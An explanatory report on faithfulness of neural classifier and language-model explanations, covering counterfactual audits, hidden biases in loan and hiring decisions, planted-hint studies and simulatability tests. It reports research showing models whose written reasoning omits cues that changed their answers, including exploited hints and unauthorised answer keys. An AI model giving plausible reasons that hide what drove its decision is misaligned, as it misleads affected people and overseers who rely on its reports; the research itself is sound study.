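# Can a Large Neural Classifier's Decisions Be Explained Faithfully?

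## What a faithful explanation would have to match

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set, such as approve or refuse for a loan application, disease or no disease for a patient's record, or husky or wolf for a photograph. Many classifiers are neural networks, and some are general-purpose language models that answer a yes-or-no question about a case described in words. Developers train such a model by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its answers are right often enough, without writing the rule it applies. They can read every one of those numbers, but doing so wouldn't show a loan officer why the model refused an application.

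Researchers have built many methods for explaining single decisions, but all of them can produce an explanation that is clear, sensible and wrong about the model. A cue is any property of the input that changes the decision, whether or not anyone has a word for it. An unnamed cue is one that the explanation does not include among its reasons. To judge whether an explanation has missed such a cue, one must first know what the explanation has to match.

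### What a nonlinear classifier computes

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The list of outputs from a layer, called its activation, is the input to the next layer, and the last layer produces a score for each label.

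Without the nonlinear functions between its layers, a neural classifier would reduce to a single weighted sum, which is easy to explain. If a loan score is 3 times income minus 2 times debt, one more unit of income adds 3 points regardless of debt. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others. The smallest example, which this report calls "equal inputs", has two features, A and B, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when they are equal.

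| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a function outputs 1 when two binary features, A and B, are equal and 0 when they differ. Raising A from 0 to 1 lowers the output when B is 0 and raises it when B is 1. Averaged over the two cases, A has no effect, and neither does B, yet together they fully determine the output. The function can be written as 1 − A − B + 2AB, where the 2AB term cannot be assigned to either feature alone. No weighted sum with a cut-off can reproduce it, because the scores for (0,0) and (1,1) would both have to lie above the cut-off and the scores for (0,1) and (1,0) below it, but in any weighted sum those two pairs have the same total. The output therefore cannot be attributed to just A or just B, and a large classifier may contain a great many such combinations among thousands of features.

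### Plausibility and two kinds of faithfulness

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision produced after the model has been trained. The alternative is to build a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish the two. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give an example of each without the other. A copy of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. If a researcher asks the audience which features they would have used and presents their answer as the model's reasons, the explanation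 is perfectly plausible but has nothing to do with the model.

An explanation can also look odd and still be faithful. If an explanation of a sentiment classifier lists "the" and "a" as the decisive words, either the explanation is wrong or the classifier relies on those words, perhaps because of an accident in its training data. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could tell whether an explanation fits the model would not need the explanation. They also reject testing whether users do better work with explanations than without. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the highlights that look better and their results improve, although no highlight reflects how the classifier decided. Unfaithful explanations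 are most dangerous where they carry legal weight, as when a judge assumes that the reasons attached to a prediction of reoffending are the ones that produced it.

An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it correctly predicts what the model does, including on changed inputs, and mechanistic faithfulness if the steps it names correspond to steps the model carries out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the same distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* and call the second kind "explanatory faithfulness". Under their definition, the intermediate values that follow from the explanation should closely match the model's activations at each layer, over a stated range of inputs.

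Sorting shows why both notions are necessary. One program finds the smallest remaining item and swaps it into the first unsorted place. Another takes the items in order and inserts each one into position among those already placed. Given 4, 2, 3, 1, the first program swaps the 4 and the 1, which sorts the list. The second produces 2, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 1, and then the sorted list. Both programs return the same result for every list, so the explanation "it looks for the smallest item first" predicts the results of both but describes the steps of only the first.

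The same thing happens in networks. Two small ones that compute equal inputs are:

- 1 − ReLU(A − B) − ReLU(B − A), which measures how far A and B differ and subtracts it;
- ReLU(A + B − 1) + ReLU(1 − A − B), which has one unit for "both are 1" and another for "both are 0".

The two networks agree on all four rows of the table, but when A and B are both one half, the difference-measuring network returns 1 and the other returns 0. So a wrong account of the steps can be harmless on familiar inputs but fail badly on unfamiliar ones, which is a large part of why people care about mechanism.

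Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests of explanations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption because different sorting algorithms can produce the same output by different steps, and they are surely right. It is also easy in practice to mistake matching outputs for matching reasoning. In the deliberately informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a small substitute network to reproduce a layer that computes absolute values. When a single data point made up about 5% of the training data, the substitute developed a unit devoted to that point. The original layer contains no such unit, so anyone reading the substitute as a description of the original would have wrongly reported that the original had memorized the point.

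### Three demands

How much an explanation has to match depends on what one asks of it. The demands below rise in strength.

1. Predict this decision.
2. Predict the model's decisions on changed inputs.
3. Match the model's internal steps.

An explanation that simply repeats the output, such as "Refused, because the model's answer was refuse", is never false and meets the demand to predict this decision, but it is uninformative. Lyu and colleagues point to a less obvious form of this problem in experiments where an observer reads an explanation and guesses the model's answer. Explanations that leak the label score well, and in the extreme case the explanation can be the label itself.

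Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that what is missing is information about the function beyond what the prediction supplies. For example, there are 16 possible functions from two binary features to a binary output. Seeing the output 1 for A = 1 and B = 1 rules out eight of them, and repeating that output rules out no more. Learning that the output would have been 0 had B been 0 rules out another four, and the sentence "the output is 1 exactly when A and B agree" leaves only one.

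Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, base their test on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. One kind of related input is a counterfactual, a copy of the original with one or a few features changed to see whether the decision changes. In their example, a language model assesses two patients whose records differ only in age, and it gives different answers about heart disease. Age therefore made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

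The result of such a test depends on which changes the tester picks. Mayne and colleagues cite a case where a model's stated reason for ranking a hummingbird above a pea is that 2 grams is more than 1. The changed question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even a faithful explanation of the first answer cannot help an observer predict the second, because the observer has to guess what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. Changing only one feature at a time can test too little, because it can miss the effects of feature combinations, as we would expect from the equal-inputs table.

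An explanation that matched the internal steps on every input would also predict every decision. But an explanation that predicts every decision can still get the steps wrong, as the sorting programs show. Post-hoc methods typically aim to match behaviour and leave the steps to mechanistic work, according to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026). Matching behaviour may be enough for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again, but it is less reassuring for an auditor who has to vouch for the model on cases unlike any in the test set.

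These requirements still leave room for disagreement about how to measure faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight criteria in a common form and argues that they differ mostly because they fill in the same incomplete requirement in different ways. Faithfulness also doesn't make an explanation of a model an explanation of the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this holds even for a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation. For example, a faithful explanation of a diagnostic classifier shows what the classifier relies on, but it takes medical research to establish whether the disease works that way.

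### Rudin's objection and the map reply

The best-known case against post-hoc explanation is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, usually cited by its 2019 journal version). Rudin argues that if an explanation were completely faithful to what the model computes, "the explanation would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original. Any explanation worth having must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no grounds for trusting any of it.

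Rudin thinks it matters more that an explanation can copy a model's predictions well and still use different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could reproduce most of a model's predictions and still be false about how the model computes them. A counterfactual input would reveal the error, since changing the recorded race while holding age and criminal history fixed would not change the model's output.

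Rudin recommends using readable models for high-stakes decisions, which may sacrifice less accuracy than people assume. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, draws on more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful features and less useful for classifying free text or photographs. Jacovi and Goldberg add that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Researchers had, for example, treated attention weights, the numbers that control how a language model combines information from different words, as inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on this.

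Jacovi and Goldberg largely agree with Rudin that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will depart from the model's reasoning for some inputs. Unlike Rudin, they conclude that faithfulness should be judged by degree, with a standard for when an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

That conclusion rests on a more general reply, that a map can be true without being complete. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses the example of the London Underground map, which omits most of the city and straightens tunnels that bend. Passengers can still find their way with it because the distortions do not affect where to change trains. Physicists similarly ignore the forces between molecules when they model gases at low pressure. On the account of idealisation that Sullivan applies, a good simplification keeps the factors that make a difference and distorts only the rest.

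The reply holds only if an explanation's simplifications do not shift blame from one cause to another. Sullivan's cautionary example is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, limited the spread of deposits from roads to 5 kilometres but let deposits from farms travel much further. This shifted blame from highways to farms, and the modellers later removed the limit. An explanation of a loan refusal that leaves out an influential cue shifts blame in the same way. Sullivan found that leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail as idealisations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a similar condition for the reasons a language model writes out. The text may leave out some internal computations, but it must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate.

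Rudin's argument also needs a qualification, because an explanation can be completely faithful to a model's behaviour without being a copy of the model. The description "It returns the list in ascending order" is enough to predict the output of both sorting programs on every input, yet it is identical to neither program. Rudin in effect allows for this by counting any model with such an explanation as interpretable. The two sides therefore disagree partly about a question of fact, whether a large classifier's decisions have descriptions that are both short and accurate. A mathematical result shows that an error-free explanation must be as complex as the function itself, but it leaves open how much shorter an explanation can be if people tolerate a few errors.

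### Four kinds of explanation

A self-explanation is a model's written explanation of its own decision, given either as reasoning before the answer or as reasons afterwards. Anyone can read it without access to the network's internals. However, a language model can give fluent reasons even when they did not lead to its answer.

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists the main ways to obtain these numbers: masking features and recording the change in output, taking gradients, fitting a simple model around the input, and computing Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide a total among the players who produced it.

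A circuit is a part of the network's internal graph that, according to the researchers who traced it, carries out a given behaviour. To find one, they look for interpretable components in the activations and trace how these affect one another from input to output. This is the most direct attempt to match the steps of the network's computation.

A decoded activation is a passage of text generated from a network's internal numbers by an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to turn another model's activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, in which a second model has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The training score measures how close it comes. A close match is evidence that the text carries information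 present in the activation, but a network can hold information that it doesn't use in its decision.

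## Cues that change decisions and are never mentioned

A reader can't tell from an explanation alone whether it leaves out a cue that affected the decision. Researchers therefore compare a model's decisions on counterfactual inputs before reading its explanations. Turpin and colleagues brought this approach to language models' written reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted suggestions in prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the worked examples so that their correct answers formed a telltale pattern. The models' answers followed the suggestions, but their chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning written before an answer) did not mention the suggestions, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

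### Pairs of inputs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether one sentence about an applicant's religion sways a model that approves or refuses loans. The auditor takes 2,500 applications, writes two versions of each that differ only in that sentence, and records the model's decision on both. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same decision on both versions | 2,230 |
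| Approved only with the sentence | 180 |
| Approved only without the sentence | 90 |

The sentence gains 90 more approvals than it loses, and 90 out of 2,500 is a shift of 3.6 percentage points.

To find out whether chance could produce such a shift, the auditor looks only at the 270 pairs where the decision flipped. If the sentence had no effect, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, so the flips should split about 135 to 135. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from an even one:

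(180 − 90)² / (180 + 90) = 8,100 / 270 = 30

When there is no real effect, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and reaches 30 less than once in ten million times.

Some flips will still be accidents, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness and can answer the same application differently on two runs. Accidental flips go in each direction about equally often, so they cancel in the difference between the two counts but not in their total. The auditor can be confident that the sentence caused a net gain of roughly 90 approvals, but cannot tell which of the 180 favourable flips it caused.

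The test can also miss a cue, because it detects flips only when more go in one direction than the other. In the equal-inputs function, changing A flips every decision, half in each direction, so McNemar's statistic is zero. The test would miss a property that helped some applicants and hurt just as many others for the same reason.

Finally, the auditor reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs and checks whether it cites religion as a reason for the decision. A mention of religion that only summarises the application doesn't count.

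### Loans, hiring and admissions

Audits of this kind used to begin with a list of suspected cues, usually race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. For each task, one language model read 30 sample inputs and proposed properties that might sway a decision, and another wrote the paired versions. A third model discarded properties whose pairs differed in more than the intended way, and a fourth checked whether the reasoning cited the property. Because testing many properties makes false positives more likely, the researchers divided the usual 5% significance level by the number of properties tested. They counted a cue as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs in which the decision flipped.

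They ran seven models, all from 2025, on three tasks: 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic applications to a university. The search turned up 52 combinations of a model and an unmentioned cue, although some of these are different ways of signalling the same thing, such as a pronoun and a first name. The shifts ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with a mean of 3.4. Some examples are:

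| Task | Model | Favoured version | Shift (points) | Flipped pairs that cite the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |

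In the religion case, adding one sentence about the applicant's affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model refused one version, citing the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. In the ethnicity case, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application listed the applicant as "Caucasian", the model described the income as inconsistent with the job and raised possible fraud. When it listed the applicant as "African American", the model described the income as strong and approved the loan.

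Every gender effect among the six models other than Grok 4.1 Fast favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

The models usually mentioned the cues with the largest effects. Living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points in one comparison, and the models always cited it. Good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points in a hiring test, where 79% of the responses cited it, but the models almost never mentioned it in loan decisions. So the cues that go unmentioned tend to be weak ones, and whether the models mention a given cue depends on the task.

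In a check on 100 samples, the model that looked for citations agreed with people 84% of the time. Its mistakes were more often citations it reported that people did not see, so the search would miss unmentioned cues more often than report false ones. The exact 30% cut-off should have a limited effect on the results, because only about 8% of the citation rates measured on flipped pairs lay between 20% and 40%. The researchers also tested their method on a model instructed to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly set aside all 40 open ones.

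The published 95% confidence intervals use a formula meant for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing that gives McNemar's test its power. A third of the intervals include zero, but this is a less serious weakness than it looks because of that mismatch. For the religion cue, the interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points barely excludes zero, while under the paired test the probability of a result this lopsided is less than one in a million.

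A more awkward gap in the method is that Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal of a cue as a mention, so they remove the cue from their results. Grok, for example, often remarks on an applicant's background and then dismisses it, in one case as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did affect the decision, that dismissal would mislead a reader more than silence would. A cue can also be mislabeled. In a small follow-up, fluency in French or German had almost no effect on hiring while Spanish had some, which suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity and not to language skill.

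Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had earlier tested by hand how race and gender affect models' hiring decisions. They gave models real résumés, varying only the candidate's name and pronouns, along with an instruction not to discriminate. The instruction worked in a bare prompt. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' justifications. They then examined the 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and again found no mention of either.

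Removing names doesn't solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous résumés about membership of a college's alumni network, and models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. To reduce the effect, they edited the activations of four open models. At each layer they computed the average activation for each of two groups, took the direction *u* from one average to the other, and moved every activation *v* to the midpoint *b* along that direction:

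*v′* = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*

This edit cut the gaps to under 2.5 points, and usually to under 1. The directions came from a separate dataset that signalled race mostly by name, yet the edit also shrank the college effect. This is good evidence that the college line affected decisions at least partly by signalling race, and that the open models had an internal representation of race that affected their decisions.

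### Planted hints

Nobody knows beforehand which properties of a résumé matter. Hint experiments avoid this problem by planting a cue strong enough to change many answers. In an example from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), a model correctly identifies the temple-mound builders as the Mississippian culture. The researchers then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam. If the model switches to Hohokam, a second model judges whether the reasoning describes the professor's influence rather than merely repeating the professor's opinion.

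Models changed their answers for no evident reason in about 1–5% of cases, whereas the cues typically made reasoning models switch in 10–30%. An accidental switch would also have to land on the hinted option to count, so accidents probably account for little of the results. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward) to reason at length before answering. Its reasoning described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", every model described the cue's influence at a rate near zero.

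Chen and colleagues (2025) had a more discouraging result for reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions, including a professor's opinion, metadata that contained the answer, and an answer key from unauthorised access. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. In another experiment, reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, but the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

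Young repeated the experiment with more explicit hints on 12 open-weight models. Of the 10,276 answers that a hint had changed, about 70% came with reasoning that acknowledged the hint, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to the more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

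That definition can matter more than the choice of model. For the professor hint, a procedure that began with keyword matching counted 97.3% of the responses as acknowledging it. Claude Sonnet 4, judging the same responses by whether the reasoning depended on the hint, counted 53.9%. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A loan applicant who sees only the final letter could therefore miss a cue that the model had discussed at length in its reasoning.

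The advantage of reasoning models may not carry over to cues that nobody planted. Arcuschin and colleagues used the loan applications to compare QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built on the same base. For each model, about 97% of the properties that significantly affected its decisions appeared in its reasoning, and three did not. A model can discuss a planted hint because it is conspicuous text, but it may never mention a preference for formal prose. Hints are also becoming a somewhat weaker test. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 uses such clues "substantially less frequently" than earlier models, although the post's title defends the method.

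### Cues without a report and cues without a name

Religion, race and a professor's opinion can all be described in ordinary words. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped loan pairs, so lack of vocabulary does not explain why it left religion out of the rest. In other cases, a model may be unable to report a cue because the information affects its answer without reaching the computation that writes the explanation.

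Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tried to determine whether models are unable to mention a hint or just leave it out. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* hint-driven responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance rose to nearly 90% at 16 attempts for one small model, Gemma 3 4B. It barely rose for small models when the hint was hidden in metadata or was a black square beside the suggested option.

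The rising curve shows that the model was able to mention the professor. It doesn't establish Zaman and Srivastava's further inference that the responses without a mention were compressed accounts of the same reasoning. A model that mentioned the hint at random 10% of the time would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The flat curves do suggest that those particular models were unable to mention the black squares, but the reasoning models that Chua and Evans tested mentioned them in 17–35% of the cases where the squares had changed the answer.

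A model's failure to mention a cue does not by itself show that the model is unable to report it. Showing inability requires comparing the model's explanation with its computation. Anthropic's researchers did this for mental arithmetic and found that a model described carrying the one although it had added the numbers in a different way.

Some cues can't be reported because they have no name. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, in which radiologists see no reliable sign of it. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than it gives a randomly chosen other patient. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

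| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, same source as the training data | 0.95–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from other hospitals | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest X-rays with bone-density features removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.82–0.84 |
| Breast density and age only | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Body mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |

The obvious candidates therefore explain very little. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, the published version of the study, reports that the X-ray models still reached 0.92–0.99 when the researchers separately tested groups of patients with similar body mass. The models also worked on cropped, noisy and degraded images, and the researchers could not trace the signal to any one region or level of detail. These classifiers predict race, but the cue is whatever property of the pixels changes the prediction, and the study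 did not identify that property.

*AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that seemed to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 but had learned to recognise where an image was taken. The strong results here on X-rays from other hospitals make it unlikely that the classifier relies only on cues specific to one hospital, but differences in imaging practice that several hospitals share could still contribute to its decisions.

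None of this shows that diagnostic models use race. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network they had trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race, which reached an AUC of 0.86. The diagnostic network therefore contained information about race, but they did not test whether that information changed any diagnosis. If it did, a radiologist could not tell by looking at the same scan.

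A similar puzzle arises with photographs of the retina, and more researchers have followed it up. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could identify a patient's sex from such photographs with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists cannot do this better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated this AUC.

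Later studies confirmed the signal but found it weaker outside the original data. Korot and colleagues, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached 0.93, but their model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another clinic. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, obtained 0.80 in a mixed patient population.

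Researchers have had less success identifying the signal. Korot and colleagues' model did much worse on eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina, which suggests that the fovea matters. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, Munk and colleagues' results pointed to the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Yamashita and colleagues proposed some factors that people could learn to use. However, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* says the specific features are still elusive, even with heat maps that mark the influential regions. A heat map can show that the fovea matters without showing how it differs between men and women.

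The automated search for unnamed cues in loan and hiring decisions also cannot find such cues, because it can test only the properties that a language model proposes in words.

### From omission to unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation which omits an influential cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, and that the steps it does report may be real. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that developers who monitor a model need its reasoning to contain enough information to catch bad behaviour, but not a full record of every influence.

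To test whether silent reasoning matters to the answer, Zaman and Srivastava separated two routes by which a hint can act. Let *x* be the question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint. Let *c* be the reasoning that the model wrote without the hint and *c*ₕ the reasoning that it wrote with the hint. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

- direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)
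- indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is removed but the reasoning written under its influence is kept. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The reasoning therefore helped determine the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards. However, the model used to detect mentions found only 31% of those that people found, so some of the reasoning counted as not mentioning the professor may have done so.

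Given this result, the suspicion of fraud in the janitor's two loan decisions could have been a real step towards the refusal, with ethnicity affecting whether that suspicion arose. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes this general pattern, in which hidden information influences the choices a model makes as it reasons while every step still looks plausible. Such an explanation may have some mechanistic faithfulness, since it names steps that contributed to the decision. It still lacks behavioural faithfulness, because a reader would expect the same decision for an applicant of another ethnicity. It also omits the only difference between the approved and refused applications, so it fails Barez and colleagues' condition that an explanation must include every causally important factor.

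That verdict applies only where the cue made a difference. A cue that changes 4% of decisions determines the outcome in those cases but is irrelevant to most decisions. In the invented loan example, 2,230 of the 2,500 applicants got the same decision with or without the sentence about religion, so an explanation that left religion out did not mislead them on that point. The percentages in the hint experiments likewise cover only the answers that a hint changed, so a disclosure rate of 25% does not mean that three quarters of all the model's explanations are unfaithful.

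Identifying which individual applicants a cue affected is harder. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version of an application only once, so a shift of 4 points could mean that religion decides the outcome for 4% of applicants, or that it slightly changes the odds for a larger group of borderline ones. An auditor could separate these possibilities by running both versions of one application a hundred times. If approvals rose from 2 to 97, religion decided that case, and an explanation that omitted it would be badly wrong. If they rose from 48 to 60, religion would be one influence among several, and the auditor could not confidently attribute any single refusal to it.

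## What models say about their own decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from all the text before it. When asked to explain a loan refusal, it continues from the application, its own answer and the question "why?". *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) treats the explanation as a separate computation from the decision, one that might reuse whatever drove the decision or might build a plausible story from the answer alone.

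Ordinary training does little to make a model give the real reasons for its decisions rather than plausible ones. The model first learns to predict human writing, which is full of people giving sensible reasons for their decisions. Later training rewards answers that people or other models rate highly, but a rater who sees only the text cannot check a stated reason against the network's computation. Training therefore doesn't penalize a model that refuses applicants because of their tone but cites their debts.

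*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. This is too strong as a claim about the architecture. While a model writes its explanation, its attention layers can still read activations that it computed when it processed the input and chose an answer. The model may therefore have access to the relevant information, but only experiments can show whether its explanation uses it.

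### Predicting decisions from explanations

Simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's other decisions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This policy would be poor, but if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can predict exactly when the model will refuse too much or too little.

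Mayne and colleagues built a test on this idea, using real records about patients, employees and bank customers:

1. The model under test reads a record and gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers choose another real record that differs from it in at most two features.
3. A predictor, which is another language model, sees both records and the answer to the original one, and guesses the answer to the changed one.
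4. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation.
5. The model under test answers the changed record, which shows which guesses were right.

The score is called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33, which means the explanations removed a third of the errors. NSG divides the gain by the room for improvement because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain only 10 points. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

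Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs from seven datasets. Every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy when averaged over five predictors, with gains from 11% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%, which is 28% of the possible improvement. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. These results are good evidence that self-explanations have some behavioural faithfulness.

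The gain varied widely by subject, with 43% on diabetes records but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictors much worse (an NSG of −30%). Some of the shortfall comes from the models' inconsistency between runs, but for Gemma 3 27B this part is small. A predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would have scored 91%, while the model's explanations achieved 35%.

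For the Qwen 3 models, explanations addressed to the user (about 135 words) predicted behaviour better than the raw reasoning (about 722 words). This is compatible with Young's finding that reasoning mentions planted hints far more often than final answers do, because a summary of the main factors can be a better guide to most decisions even when it omits an influence that the reasoning mentioned.

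Sometimes all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest share, and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the highest. These figures are upper limits on how often an explanation misled all five, since some predictors might have guessed wrong without it.

In one of these failures, GPT-5.2 faced a version of the trolley problem in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It went straight, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it followed the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, so the inconsistency is unlikely to be a random slip.

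### Explanations from outside models

An explanation might help a predictor simply because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They then compared the gains:

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with outside explanations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
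| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

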